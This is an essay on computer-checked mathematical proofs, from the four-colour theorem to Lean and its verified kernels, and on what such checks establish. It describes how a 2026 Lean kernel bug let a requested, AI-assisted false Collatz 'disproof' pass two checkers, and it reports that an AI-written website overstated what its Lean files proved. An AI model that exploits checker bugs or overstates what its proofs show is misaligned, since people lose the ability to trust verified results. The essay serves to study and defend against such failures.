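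Showing that a configuration is reducible is laborious but straightforward. In 1913 George Birkhoff did it for a diamond of four pentagons with six countries around it. There are essentially 31 ways to colour the ring of six. Sixteen of them extend to the diamond directly, and colour swaps turn each of the other 15 into one that does. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 colourings to check.

Showing that a set is unavoidable takes a cleverer method, called discharging. It gives every country with k sides a charge of 6 − k, so a pentagon has charge 1, a hexagon 0 and a heptagon −1. Euler's formula implies that the charges on the whole map always add up to 12. Wilson uses this to prove a result from 1904 that if every country has at least five sides, some pentagon must touch another pentagon or a hexagon.

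Suppose that no pentagon does. Then all the neighbours of a pentagon have seven or more sides, and each pentagon can give a fifth of a unit of charge to each of its five neighbours. The pentagons and hexagons then have no charge. A heptagon could end up with a positive charge only if at least six of its seven neighbours were pentagons, but then two of those pentagons would touch. Countries with more sides start even further below zero and cannot become positive either. So no country has a positive charge, which is impossible because the total is still 12.

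### What people checked and what computers checked

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed the proof at the University of Illinois in 1976, with John Koch's help on the programs. They used the same kind of argument as the one about pentagons, but with 487 rules for moving charge around. They applied these rules by hand, examining about 10,000 neighbourhoods of countries. Computers spent about 1,200 hours testing configurations for reducibility. Appel and Haken estimated that a person would need five years of 40-hour weeks to check the output for one of the harder configurations.

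Sources give different numbers of configurations, mostly because Appel and Haken kept shortening the list. According to Wilson, it had 1,936 entries in the preprint, 1,482 in the version published in 1977, and 1,405 later. Some entries in the preprint were repeats, and others contained a smaller configuration already on the list. Thomas, in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998), gives 1,476 and doesn't explain the difference.

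Many mathematicians worried about the computer's part in the proof. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, remarks that nobody seemed bothered about errors in the part done by hand, though there was more reason to worry about those. Appel's daughter Laurel went through 700 pages of detailed working and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. She corrected all but fifty on the spot, and the rest took five days. Appel recalled that at one early talk, the listeners over forty could not believe a proof by computer, while those under forty could not believe one that relied on 700 pages of hand calculation.

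The first draft of Appel and Haken's proof of the four color theorem had 800 known mistakes, yet the theorem survived. If a configuration turned out not to be reducible, they could usually find others to replace it. Lipton (2009), in *The Four Color Theorem*, recalls Haken explaining this, and compares the proof to a bridge built stronger than it needs to be. A proof in which every step depends on the one before has no such margin. A person can't learn which sort of proof they have by checking lines one at a time, because they need to know how its parts fit together.

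Few people checked the published proof closely. Thomas reports that Ulrich Schmidt made the most thorough attempt, and got through about 40 per cent of the discharging part in the year allowed for a master's thesis. Schmidt found an error, which took Haken two weeks to fix. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check the proof in the 1990s and gave up after a week. They then spent a year on their own proof, with 633 configurations and only 32 discharging rules.

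This team had the computer do the discharging part as well, because they trusted it more than people with long case analyses. That part came to about 13,000 lines in a formal language. A person can read any of them, but Thomas admits that the team lacked the persistence to check them all. Instead, one of his students wrote a new version of the discharging part in a different programming language, and a student in another group confirmed both parts with independent programs. Gonthier points out in *Formal Proof* (2008) that running the same program again is weak evidence, because it repeats any mistake the programmer made. The new programs came much closer to the independent second reading that Hume's problem requires.

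In 2000 Georges Gonthier began verifying part of the team's code with the proof assistant Coq. He succeeded, but the formal statement of what the code should do could still have been wrong. Settling that required formalising the whole theorem, which took until 2005. Gonthier wrote a procedure for testing configurations and proved that any configuration it accepts is reducible. Proving a particular configuration reducible then takes two short commands, one to apply this general result and one to run the procedure. For the largest configurations, the run covers about 20 million cases. A patient person could follow the general result but not the run.

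### Tymoczko's argument and three replies

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-colour proof had changed what a mathematical proof is. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct the argument roughly like this:

1. Proofs, as mathematicians have traditionally understood them, are convincing, surveyable and formalisable.
2. The four-colour proof is convincing and formalisable, but it is not surveyable, because nobody could verify the computer's part in a lifetime.
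3. Mathematicians have to rely on the computer instead, and their confidence in it rests on empirical facts, as confidence in a laboratory instrument does.
4. The four-colour theorem is therefore the first theorem that people know a posteriori, that is, partly through experience, and the concept of proof has to change to allow for this.

Tymoczko concluded from this that mathematics has some empirical content and sometimes relies on experiments, and that its theorems are not always more certain than the results of natural science. He illustrated the worry with a story about Martian mathematicians who come to accept whatever Simon, a genius among them, declares to be true, without any proof. Lamberov (2024), in *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof*, replies that a computer is not an oracle like Simon, since people build computers and can explain how they work. The reply is fair,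 but nobody can go through the computer's whole calculation, just as nobody can go through Simon's reasoning.

In 1980, Paul Teller rejected the idea that surveyability is part of being a proof (premise 1). Teller argued that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that a proof nobody has managed to check may still be a good one. If I cannot follow a complicated proof by an excellent mathematician, it does not become a proof in some new sense. Lamberov wonders how humans could judge what mathematics is like apart from human limits. Even if Teller is right about the word "proof", someone who cannot follow the argument still needs a reason to believe it is correct. Teller accepts that such worries can be legitimate.

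Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also in 1980, were willing to accept that the computer brings in empirical grounds, but denied that this was new, so they disputed the word "first" in step 4. Someone who multiplies two ten-digit numbers on paper relies on having copied the digits correctly, which they know from experience rather than arithmetic. The history of the four-colour proof supports Detlefsen and Luker, since the part done by hand also needed a month of proofreading. It is harder to say whether the difference in scale matters, since a person can redo a multiplication in a few minutes but not the computer's part of the proof.

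The mathematician Edward Swart, who had come close to proving the theorem too, objected to the inference that a result proved with a computer is known only a posteriori (steps 3 and 4). Swart (1980) argued that it is reasonable to regard all mathematical truths as a priori, however people arrive at them. He also questioned whether the four-colour proof is a special case. Every proof by cases reduces a theorem to a finite list, shows that the list is complete, and then checks each entry. Some lists are short enough to check in one's head and others need a computer, but there is no obvious point where one kind of proof becomes another. Still, Swart proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem, which suggests he thought the manner of checking mattered.

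The logician Dag Prawitz later took a position between these views. He agreed with Tymoczko that people know the four-colour theorem only a posteriori, but added that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more confidence than a human's. Proof assistants also raise the question of whether such confidence is more than trust.

### Seeing every step and seeing the whole

Secco and Pereira notice that Tymoczko uses "survey" loosely, sometimes to mean taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes to mean verifying every step. Tymoczko conceded that a complete printout of the computer's work would not be much use to mathematicians, so he seems to have realised that a proof can be surveyable in one sense but not the other.

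O. Bradley Bassler named two kinds of surveyability, local and global, in *The Surveyability of Mathematical Proof* (2006). A proof is locally surveyable if a person can verify each step, and globally surveyable if a person can grasp that the steps together are enough to prove the theorem. Descartes wanted a single exercise to provide both. Lamberov considers the four-colour proof globally but not locally surveyable, because its general idea, main parts and the connections between them are clear, but it has far too many individual steps for anyone to follow.

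In "The Surveyability of Long Proofs" (2009), Edwin Coleman argues that nearly all justifications in mathematics are long, once we include the earlier results they depend on. They remain surveyable because mathematicians write them down, so a reader who doubts some part can look it up. This account fits textbooks and journals better than it fits the 1976 computation for the four-color theorem, because no computer had printed out the complete proof of reducibility for a reader to consult.

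Lamberov adds a "mesoscopic" level between the local and the global, where a reader grasps a group of small steps as one. In one of Kempe's colour swaps, for example, exchanging red and green along a chain of fifty countries changes fifty colours, but a reader pictures it as a single move and sees why no two neighbours end up with the same colour. Lamberov connects this ability with spatial intuition and hopes that some newer formal languages will let people use it when they read machine-checked proofs, but says the idea probably needs empirical study.

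Global surveyability contributes to understanding. The four-colour proof fails for maps on the surface of a doughnut, for example, where some maps need seven colours. Someone who has grasped the overall argument can explain why without looking at a single configuration. On a doughnut the charges add up to 0 instead of 12, so there is no contradiction if every country ends up with zero or negative charge. Someone who had checked thousands of individual colourings but did not know the plan could not explain this.

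But a person can see that the steps are enough without seeing why the theorem is true, as with the case-by-case refutation of the chessboard. The writer Ian Stewart complained of this in the four-colour proof, calling the answer "a kind of monstrous coincidence". The proof shows that an unavoidable set of reducible configurations exists, which is enough to prove the theorem, but it doesn't explain why such a set exists.

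On Hamami and Morris's account, we can say roughly which parts of the plan have reasons behind them. Kempe's argument failed for the pentagon, which is a good reason to look for larger configurations. Some of the discharging rules also have good reasons behind them. Thomas gives a geometric interpretation of the simplest rules in the 1990s proof, but says that the team found the others by trial and error, with no geometric idea behind them, so a reader has no such idea to recover.

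The people who worked on the four colour problem understood some things that they never put into the proof. Heinrich Heesch, who invented discharging, could judge by eye whether a configuration was reducible, and was right at least 80 per cent of the time. He also identified three features that seem to prevent a configuration from being reducible. Nobody has proved that they always do, but Appel and Haken saved a great deal of computer time by avoiding configurations that had them. Gonthier reports that he also learned from formalising the proof, which takes work that someone who only runs the finished file through Coq does not do. Having to spell out every step made him look for symmetries and simplifications, and this led to a new way of defining when a map is planar.

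Mathematicians have continued to look for a more satisfying proof. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) describes the theorem as a problem that still bothers researchers after being solved. Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues give the new proof in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026). Earlier proofs showed that a map has at least one place where it can be reduced to a smaller map. The new one shows that the number of such places grows in proportion to the size of the map, and that they occur even in large "flat" regions where the charge is zero everywhere.

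This makes the theorem look less like a coincidence, because reducible configurations appear almost everywhere in a map. It also gives a faster way to colour maps. But the proof uses more than 8,200 configurations, and like every other correct proof of the theorem, it depends on a computer. Inoue and colleagues want people to read and understand everything except the running of the programs, but they say no human needs to look at the configurations.

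## What a proof assistant's approval establishes and what it leaves to trust

In 1976, anyone who relied on the four-colour theorem had to trust programs written only for that problem. A proof assistant uses the same checker for every theorem, so many people have a reason to look for its faults. When mathematicians now say that a computer has checked a proof, they usually mean that the proof assistant Lean has accepted it.

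### How a proof becomes something a program can check

Programming languages sort values into types. The value 7, for example, has the type "whole number". If a programmer declares that a function returns a whole number, the computer can check the code before running it and reject a version that returns text. Lean extends this idea to mathematics by treating a statement as a type whose values are the statement's proofs, so proving a statement means constructing a value of that type.

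A proof that 6 is even, for instance, consists of the number 3 and a proof that 6 = 2 × 3. The theorem that m × n is even whenever n is even becomes a function. Its inputs are m, n and a proof that n is even, which consists of a number k and a proof that n = 2 × k. It returns a proof that m × n is even, which consists of the number m × k and a proof that m × n = 2 × (m × k). The kernel checks once that the function's output has the right type whatever the inputs are. Because it does this without trying individual numbers, a finite check can cover infinitely many of them.

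People seldom write such functions by hand. Other parts of Lean build them from instructions, but nobody has to trust those parts, as Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). People don't have to trust an AI model that writes the instructions either. They have to trust only the kernel, which should be small enough for a programmer to read in full and for others to reimplement.

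A proof can also cite earlier results. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Mathlib, Lean's shared library, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

### The axioms underneath

Most proofs in Lean use no axioms beyond three standard ones. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second, the axiom of choice, lets a proof pick a member of any nonempty collection without specifying which. The third lets people treat related objects as equal, as we do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4.

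Anyone can add further axioms, including false ones, so Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem. The list also shows any use of "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, uses "sorry" to "prove" that 2 = 2, and it would also work for 2 = 3. According to the Lean Language Reference, the tick marks beside a finished theorem do not rule out a missing proof, because they appear even if an earlier result that the theorem cites has a gap in its proof.

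The kernel cannot check whether Lean's axioms and rules contradict each other. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, compares mathematicians to people living at the top of a tall tower after a small fire lower down, most of whom carry on as if nothing had happened. Lean adds little to the risk of contradiction that mathematicians already accept. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner showing that standard set theory can be translated into a type theory like Lean's, and that the reverse translation works if one also assumes that some very large infinite sets exist.

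### The false theorem that Lean accepted

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Kumar's file had no gaps and Lean's kernel accepted it, but it exploited a bug in the kernel and proved nothing about the conjecture.

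The bug concerned types defined in terms of other types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles these by building an auxiliary type. As de Moura explains, a parameter that the original type never used would disappear from the auxiliary one, so the kernel never checked it. Someone could put a nonsensical expression there and derive a contradiction. Everything follows from a contradiction, so the kernel could then accept any theorem. Nobody would have done this by accident, because the part of Lean that reads ordinary proofs catches the bad expression, and bypassing it required code that sent the definition straight to the kernel. The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

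Lean's users could also check proofs with nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language. But a week-old version of nanoda also accepted the disproof, because an unrelated bug that had just been fixed let through the same expression that the official kernel had failed to check. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report.

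A second reader helped with Hume's problem only as far as the two readers' mistakes were independent. A person or an AI system that knows of a bug in each of two checkers can write an invalid proof that both accept, so multiplying the checkers' small error probabilities doesn't give the chance that both will fail.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported something close to one. An AI system searching for further mistakes in Lean's kernel had found several, and nanoda, an independent checker, caught them all, though none came from a proof that anyone was relying on. Further AI testing found three more soundness bugs, which *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) lists as fixed.

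Paulson's main complaint is that Lean's kernel does too much. In Isabelle, the proof assistant he created, users derive complicated types from a few basic principles. The derivations are tedious, but they happen outside the kernel, so a mistake in them cannot produce a contradiction. The Collatz episode supports Paulson, since the bug was in the kind of machinery that Isabelle keeps out of its kernel.

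### Checkers that have been proved correct

A more thorough remedy is to prove that a checker never accepts a contradiction. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) presented a checker written in Lean itself, so that theorems could be proved about it, and proved parts of it correct. In July 2026 the proof did not yet cover the types involved in the Collatz bug, and the checker had the same bug because its code for those types copied the official kernel's method.

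In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner describes looking for a faster route while on leave that summer. His first attempt was a checker that justified each of its steps in a simpler logic based on sets. It handled a good part of Mathlib but was too slow to be practical. His next checker, con-leche, comes with a single proof that covers every run. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, there is a way to interpret them all as claims about sets that makes the theorems true. No interpretation makes a contradiction true, so con-leche can never accept one.

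This guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent. It also depends on the official kernel, which checked the proof about con-leche. A bug in the kernel would matter only if the proof happened to exploit it, and people can run the proof through other checkers. The compiler that turns con-leche into machine code could also make mistakes, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the language Rust and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both versions in the same way to go unnoticed.

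Since October 2026, Lean has shipped with nanoda, Carneiro's checker, con-leche and con-ron, and a single command runs a proof through all of them. People used con-leche to check the Riemann proof soon after it appeared. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, but some AI-written proofs are far larger than Mathlib, and de Moura says the current way of running external checkers does not scale to them. Anyone can in principle repeat a check, but when Kevin Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores.

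### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard tells this story in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which sets out four questions to ask when somebody says that Lean has checked their proof, especially if an AI system wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem it is supposed to express?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it really prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

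Answering the second question mostly takes a big enough computer. Answering the third includes looking for gaps and extra axioms, and making sure that the code has not changed what the statement means, for example by redefining addition. Running other checkers is a good way to answer the fourth.

The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. For these it recommends the tool comparator. The user writes the statement in their own file, and comparator builds the submitted code in isolation, sends the proof to the kernel and confirms that it proves the user's statement. These checks were not enough to stop the July bug, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026). However, Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try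 to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

Buzzard's main example is the collection of 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. He says that around 45 per cent (about 325 papers) came with some Lean code, but later gives the number of theorems with code as 290. For about 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard suspects that it released the papers before some of the formalisations were finished. But a reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that Lean has checked its main theorem. By November, people had not yet worked through all four questions for many of the papers, though Buzzard had no reason to think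 that any would fail.

The first question is easy to neglect because no program answers it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports on an AI-written website's audit of its own 26 Lean files using the four questions. After two files were repaired to compile under the newest version of Lean, six checkers accepted all 26, but thirteen sentences on the website overstated what the files proved.

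### How a valid proof can establish the wrong thing

Here is a definition of a prime number in Lean, followed by the statement of a theorem:

```
def IsPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∃ d, d ∣ p ∧ (d = 1 ∨ d = p)

theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : n > 2) (h' : Even n) :
  ∃ p q, IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime q ∧ n = p + q
```

The theorem looks like Goldbach's conjecture about sums of two primes, but it has a very short proof: take p = 1 and q = n − 1. Lean will accept this proof, which has no gaps, needs no extra axioms and exploits no bug.

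The mistake is in the definition of a prime, which uses the symbol ∃ ("there is"). It counts p as prime if some divisor of p equals 1 or p. Every number is divisible by 1, so every number counts as prime. The definition should require every divisor to be 1 or p, and exclude the number 1. The kernel has correctly confirmed only that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers, which need not be prime.

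Mathlib has the correct definition of a prime. Its maintainers have also checked its statements of several famous theorems and conjectures, as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out. An expert can usually read a statement easily if it uses only Mathlib's definitions. Statements that need definitions Mathlib doesn't have yet are much harder to read. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Its statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them.

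Buzzard thinks that Axiom's proof is by far the best evidence that its statement of the theorem is right. The theorem says that a certain list of groups is complete, so if a wrong definition had removed a group from the list, the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But the proof is no evidence against a definition that is too loose. If some entry on the list covered every group, the theorem would be as easy to prove as the false Goldbach.

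*LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collects mismatches between intended results and their formal versions from real projects. One project had proved a result about sequences of random gains, where each gain averages zero given everything known before it. The formal version mistakenly required each gain to be known one round in advance. A gain that is known in advance and still averages zero must be zero, so the theorem covered only sequences in which every gain is zero. The developers later corrected the definition.

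### What people still have to judge

Kallel and El Louadi distinguish three layers of verification. The first is whether every step of the derivation is valid, which the kernel checks. The second is statement fidelity, or whether the formal statement and its definitions mean what the original question meant. Checking this requires an expert who knows both the mathematics and Lean. The third is significance, or whether the result is new and worth knowing, which the field decides over time.

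They argue that no machine can take over the second layer completely. To compare a formal statement with an informal question, a program would need a formal version of the question, and somebody would have to decide whether that version was faithful. However many times this repeats, a person eventually has to judge that a formal sentence means what they had in mind.

They seem to be right about where the process ends, but machines can do a lot before then. Someone who suspects the definition of IsPrime can use Lean to try to prove that 4 is prime, and the proof will succeed, revealing the mistake. AI models can also check whether a formal statement matches an informal one. Qiu and colleagues gave six models 197 pairs of such statements, of which 110 did not match. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, classified 82.7 per cent correctly, while answering "no match" every time would have scored 56 per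 cent. Its accuracy is a little uncertain, because another OpenAI model proposed the reference answers and people reviewed only its low-confidence answers.

The part that people have to read can be small. Kallel and El Louadi measured ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026 and found that the proofs took up 379 times as much text as the statements. One statement, for a claimed counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes, is only 223 lines long. But the statements introduce 218 definitions of their own instead of using Mathlib's, and someone has to compare each with its usual meaning. Very few people know enough about both Connes's field and Lean to do that for the counterexample. The project's records describe its review as the work of AI agents.

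Careful people can also miss small differences between a formal statement and the intended one. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture shows that within a ball of radius r, the density of a sphere packing is at most π/√18 + c/r for some constant c. A later reader noticed that the formal statement allows a different c for each packing, while the intended one uses the same c for all of them. Both versions give the same limit for very large balls, but the intended one is stronger because it also limits how far any packing can exceed π/√18 in a smaller ball.

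Kallel and El Louadi may overstate how much the kernel leaves open in the dispute about the Connes counterexample, which was still going on in late August. A critic claimed that the groups in the proof lack a property the conjecture requires. Kallel and El Louadi count this as a problem of fidelity, but they also report that the formal statement includes the property and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel has already checked that the groups have it, and the critic is wrong about that property unless the kernel is faulty. Other definitions may still need checking.

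### What kind of belief this gives

Even if all four of Buzzard's questions have good answers, most people who believe the theorem will have read neither the proof nor the code of any checker. The philosopher John Hardwig discussed a similar situation in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), using the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced the evidence alone. Hardwig argued that you can have good reasons to believe something because you have good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons to believe it. Refusing to rely on others would often be irrational, since your own judgement would be worse informed. But then either a person can know something without having the evidence, or only the group knows it.

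Hardwig's physicists each had part of the evidence. But if an AI system writes a proof that nobody reads, perhaps no one has followed the reasons, so it is less clear whom the believer depends on.

In 1998, Tyler Burge compared computers with memory. As Duede and Davey explain, he thought that people are entitled by default to rely on their memory, and likewise on a program that carries out reasoning they understand. They lose this entitlement if they have a reason to doubt the memory or the program, but they don't need to rule out every such reason beforehand. So on this view, contrary to Tymoczko, they don't need a premise about how reliable computers are. Relying on a thermometer is different because it goes beyond reasoning.

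The Collatz bug is a difficult case for this view. After July 2026, Lean's users had a reason for doubt. To remove it, they had to find out which kernel version they were running and whether someone had written the proof to exploit the bug. Burge can say that they lost their entitlement for a while and then regained it. But the entitlement was supposed to hold by default, and the official advice is now to treat any unreviewed AI proof as possibly malicious. For such proofs, a good part of our confidence seems to come from evidence about the checkers, such as how many people have tried to break them.

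In 2007, Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord offered a different defense of a priori knowledge from computer proofs, based on separating finding a proof from checking it. A proof can come from luck, a huge program or a guess, as long as a checker confirms it. They argued that people need to trust only one small, simple and fixed program, and that a proof it has checked can justify belief much as a proof that people can survey does. This distinction explains well why an AI model's opacity need not matter. However, Lean's kernel needed several repairs in the summer of 2026, so it was neither as simple nor as fixed as their argument requires, though a checker like con-leche comes closer.

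Duede and Davey apply similar reasoning to neural networks. They imagine a network that has never made a mistake in deciding whether a map needs more than four colours. If it approved every map on Appel and Haken's list, its record would be good evidence for the result. But nobody could say what method it had used, so its users would not know the result by reasoning. If the network also supplied a colouring for each map, a simple program could check every colouring, and the network's workings would no longer matter.

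This depends on the checker being transparent to the people who use it. Appel and Haken knew exactly what their program was doing, but few mathematicians know Lean's kernel that well. Someone who has never looked at how the kernel works is closer to Hardwig's physicists, because that person is trusting people who do understand it, such as de Moura and Breitner. Two people can therefore rely on the same check and have different kinds of grounds for believing the theorem.

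Even if Burge is right and a machine check can give a priori knowledge, which rests on reasoning and not on experience, that knowledge is not first-hand. Knowledge from a remembered proof is usually both a priori and first-hand, because the proof you remember is your own. The user of a kernel never had the proof in mind and has nothing to go back to except another run of the program.

In other ways the kernel is better than memory or a colleague. Its accuracy doesn't depend on the length of the proof or the author's reputation. But if it has a bug, it makes the same mistake every time, and an opponent who finds the bug can exploit it repeatedly. A colleague is much less reliable at checking thousands of lines, but also notices things nobody asked about. For example, most mathematicians who saw a one-line proof of Goldbach's conjecture would immediately ask what definition of a prime it used.

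## Long proofs before 2026: who checked them and who understood them

Long before AI systems wrote proofs, mathematicians relied on some proofs that no single person had read in full. Colleagues had checked some in pieces, and computers had checked others. Even after accepting a theorem, mathematicians often spent decades reworking its proof.

### The classification of finite simple groups

Finite simple groups are the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to the classification theorem, each one belongs to one of three infinite types or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. The proof has to show that no other finite simple groups exist.

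The University of Warwick's *Classification of Finite Simple Groups* gives the length of the proof as around 20,000 journal pages. The people working on the proof were much less sure of the length. Daniel Gorenstein, who came closest to managing the project, estimated 5,000 to 10,000 pages around 1980, and by 1994 the estimate had risen to between 10,000 and 15,000.

Some experts accepted parts of the proof without being able to follow them. *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* (Habgood-Coote and Tanswell, 2023) takes several examples from a history by Alma Steingart. Paul Fong, reviewing a 260-page paper, admitted to having "neither read nor followed all of the details". Gorenstein made a similar admission about a paper by John Walter, and said in a 1981 interview that the referee couldn't follow it either. Steingart concludes that group theorists came to rely on personal trust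 and reputation when judging such papers.

Gorenstein dated the completion of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups to February 1981. But the part about one class, the quasithin groups, relied on a faulty sketch. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith did not close the gap until 2004, in a monograph of about 1,000 pages. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell think that group theorists may have had good reasons in 1980 to believe that the proof had no serious errors, but that they could not have known this.

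Everyone involved knew that the classification papers contained many smaller mistakes. Group theorists called these "local errors" and expected to repair them with known techniques. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell call a proof fixable if experts can easily correct all its errors without substantial new mathematics. The classification covers too many areas for any single expert to do this, so it was fixable only by the community. A sceptic might object that the word "local" plays down the errors, since nobody has defined where local errors end. The quasithin gap supports this objection, because filling it took a good deal of new mathematics.

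The proof could also have missed a group. Gorenstein answered that so many people had worked on the problem, from such different directions, that somebody would have noticed. This argument is reasonable if people keep looking, are good at it, and report what they find. Anyone who found a new sporadic group would certainly have published it, but someone who finds an error in a paper usually writes only to the author. The lack of published reports is therefore weaker evidence against errors in the papers than against a missing group. John Thompson, one of the leading group theorists, was less confident that no group was missing. When a colleague asked him to imagine that St Peter would not let him into heaven until he found the one group they had missed, Thompson thought he would have no chance of finding it.

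Group theorists next wanted a better proof. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began a second-generation version to correct local errors and make it clear how the parts fit together. The work was also urgent, because some results had never been written down and the people who knew them were getting old. Smith said in 2015, "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget." The three expected the new version to take 3,000 to 4,000 pages, and they and their successors had published eight of a planned eleven volumes by 2018.

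Axiom's formal proof greatly reduces the risk that an unnoticed error survives. It does less to address Smith's worry, which also concerns know-how, such as recognising which technique to try on a new problem. A person might recover this know-how from a formal proof, but that may take as much work as learning it from the original papers.

### Referees who ran out of energy

A pyramid of oranges fills about 74 per cent of the space it occupies. Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, completed with the help of his student Samuel Ferguson. The proof consisted of about 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. Hales had reduced the problem to about 5,000 ways spheres can cluster around a central one, and used computers to rule out each possible counterexample.

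The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a team of twelve referees led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. They held a seminar on it and worked for about four years. They reported that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct, but couldn't certify it and had no energy left to continue. The editor told Hales that the referees had tested many individual claims and found them all correct, though some had looked doubtful and taken weeks to confirm.

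Spot checks alone would hardly justify 99 per cent confidence, even if the referees concentrated on the doubtful claims. Much of their confidence must have come from what they learned about Hales through these checks, so it was partly trust in him.

The journal published the paper in 2005. By then Hales had started a project to formalise the whole proof, which he and 21 collaborators finished in 2014 using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. Hales also rewrote the argument for human readers because the team needed a clearer text to work from. The formal proof settled the referees' remaining doubt, but the argument was still a long elimination of cases.

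Mathematicians had hoped for something more like Maryna Viazovska's 2016 solution of the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions, which takes about 25 pages. Viazovska constructed a single function that limits the density of every packing. Years earlier, Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had shown that such a function would solve the problem and predicted that it existed. Rupert Li has since shown that this method cannot give the exact answer in three dimensions. A short explanation of Kepler's conjecture, if one exists, would need a different idea.

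### Two hundred terabytes

A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. In the 1980s Ronald Graham offered 100 dollars to anyone who could determine whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this can be done for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. Their program split the problem into about a million cases, and 800 processor cores worked through them in two days.

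The resulting proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. Nobody could read it, but Heule and his colleagues had a separate program check it. Luís Cruz-Filipe, Joao Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp later verified the result again with a checker they had proved correct in Coq. Although the file was tens of thousands of times larger than Hales's programs and data, checking it was much easier than refereeing his proof because a simple program can check every step in the same way.

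People still wanted to know what is special about 7,825. It is the longest side of seven Pythagorean triples, including (625, 7,800, 7,825) and (5,180, 5,865, 7,825). If 625 and 7,800 are both red, then 7,825 must be blue. If 5,180 and 5,865 are both blue, it must be red. The theorem implies that in any successful colouring of the smaller numbers, one of the seven triples forces 7,825 to be blue and another forces it to be red. But the proof gives no reason for this that a person could use, and checking all of it would not help anyone learn whether three colours are enough for every whole number.

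### The proof that experts could not follow

The abc conjecture is about sums a + b = c in which the three positive whole numbers have no common factor. Let d be the product of the distinct primes that divide a, b or c. In 1 + 8 = 9, those primes are 2 and 3, so d is 6, which is less than c. The conjecture is that c rarely exceeds d by much. More exactly, for every ε > 0, only finitely many such sums have c > d^(1+ε). The sum 1 + 8 = 9 is one of them when ε is 0.2, since 6^1.2 is about 8.6.

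In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture. The published versions total about 700 pages, far fewer than the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The main obstacle for readers was a large body of new concepts, called inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which very few people outside Mochizuki's circle felt they had understood.

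Three months later O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, wrote that an argument is a proof only if its author can readily convince other mathematicians, and that convincing them is the author's job. This is a good description of how mathematicians come to accept a proof, and they didn't accept Mochizuki's. Taken literally, though, it would mean that an argument could become a proof without a word of it changing.

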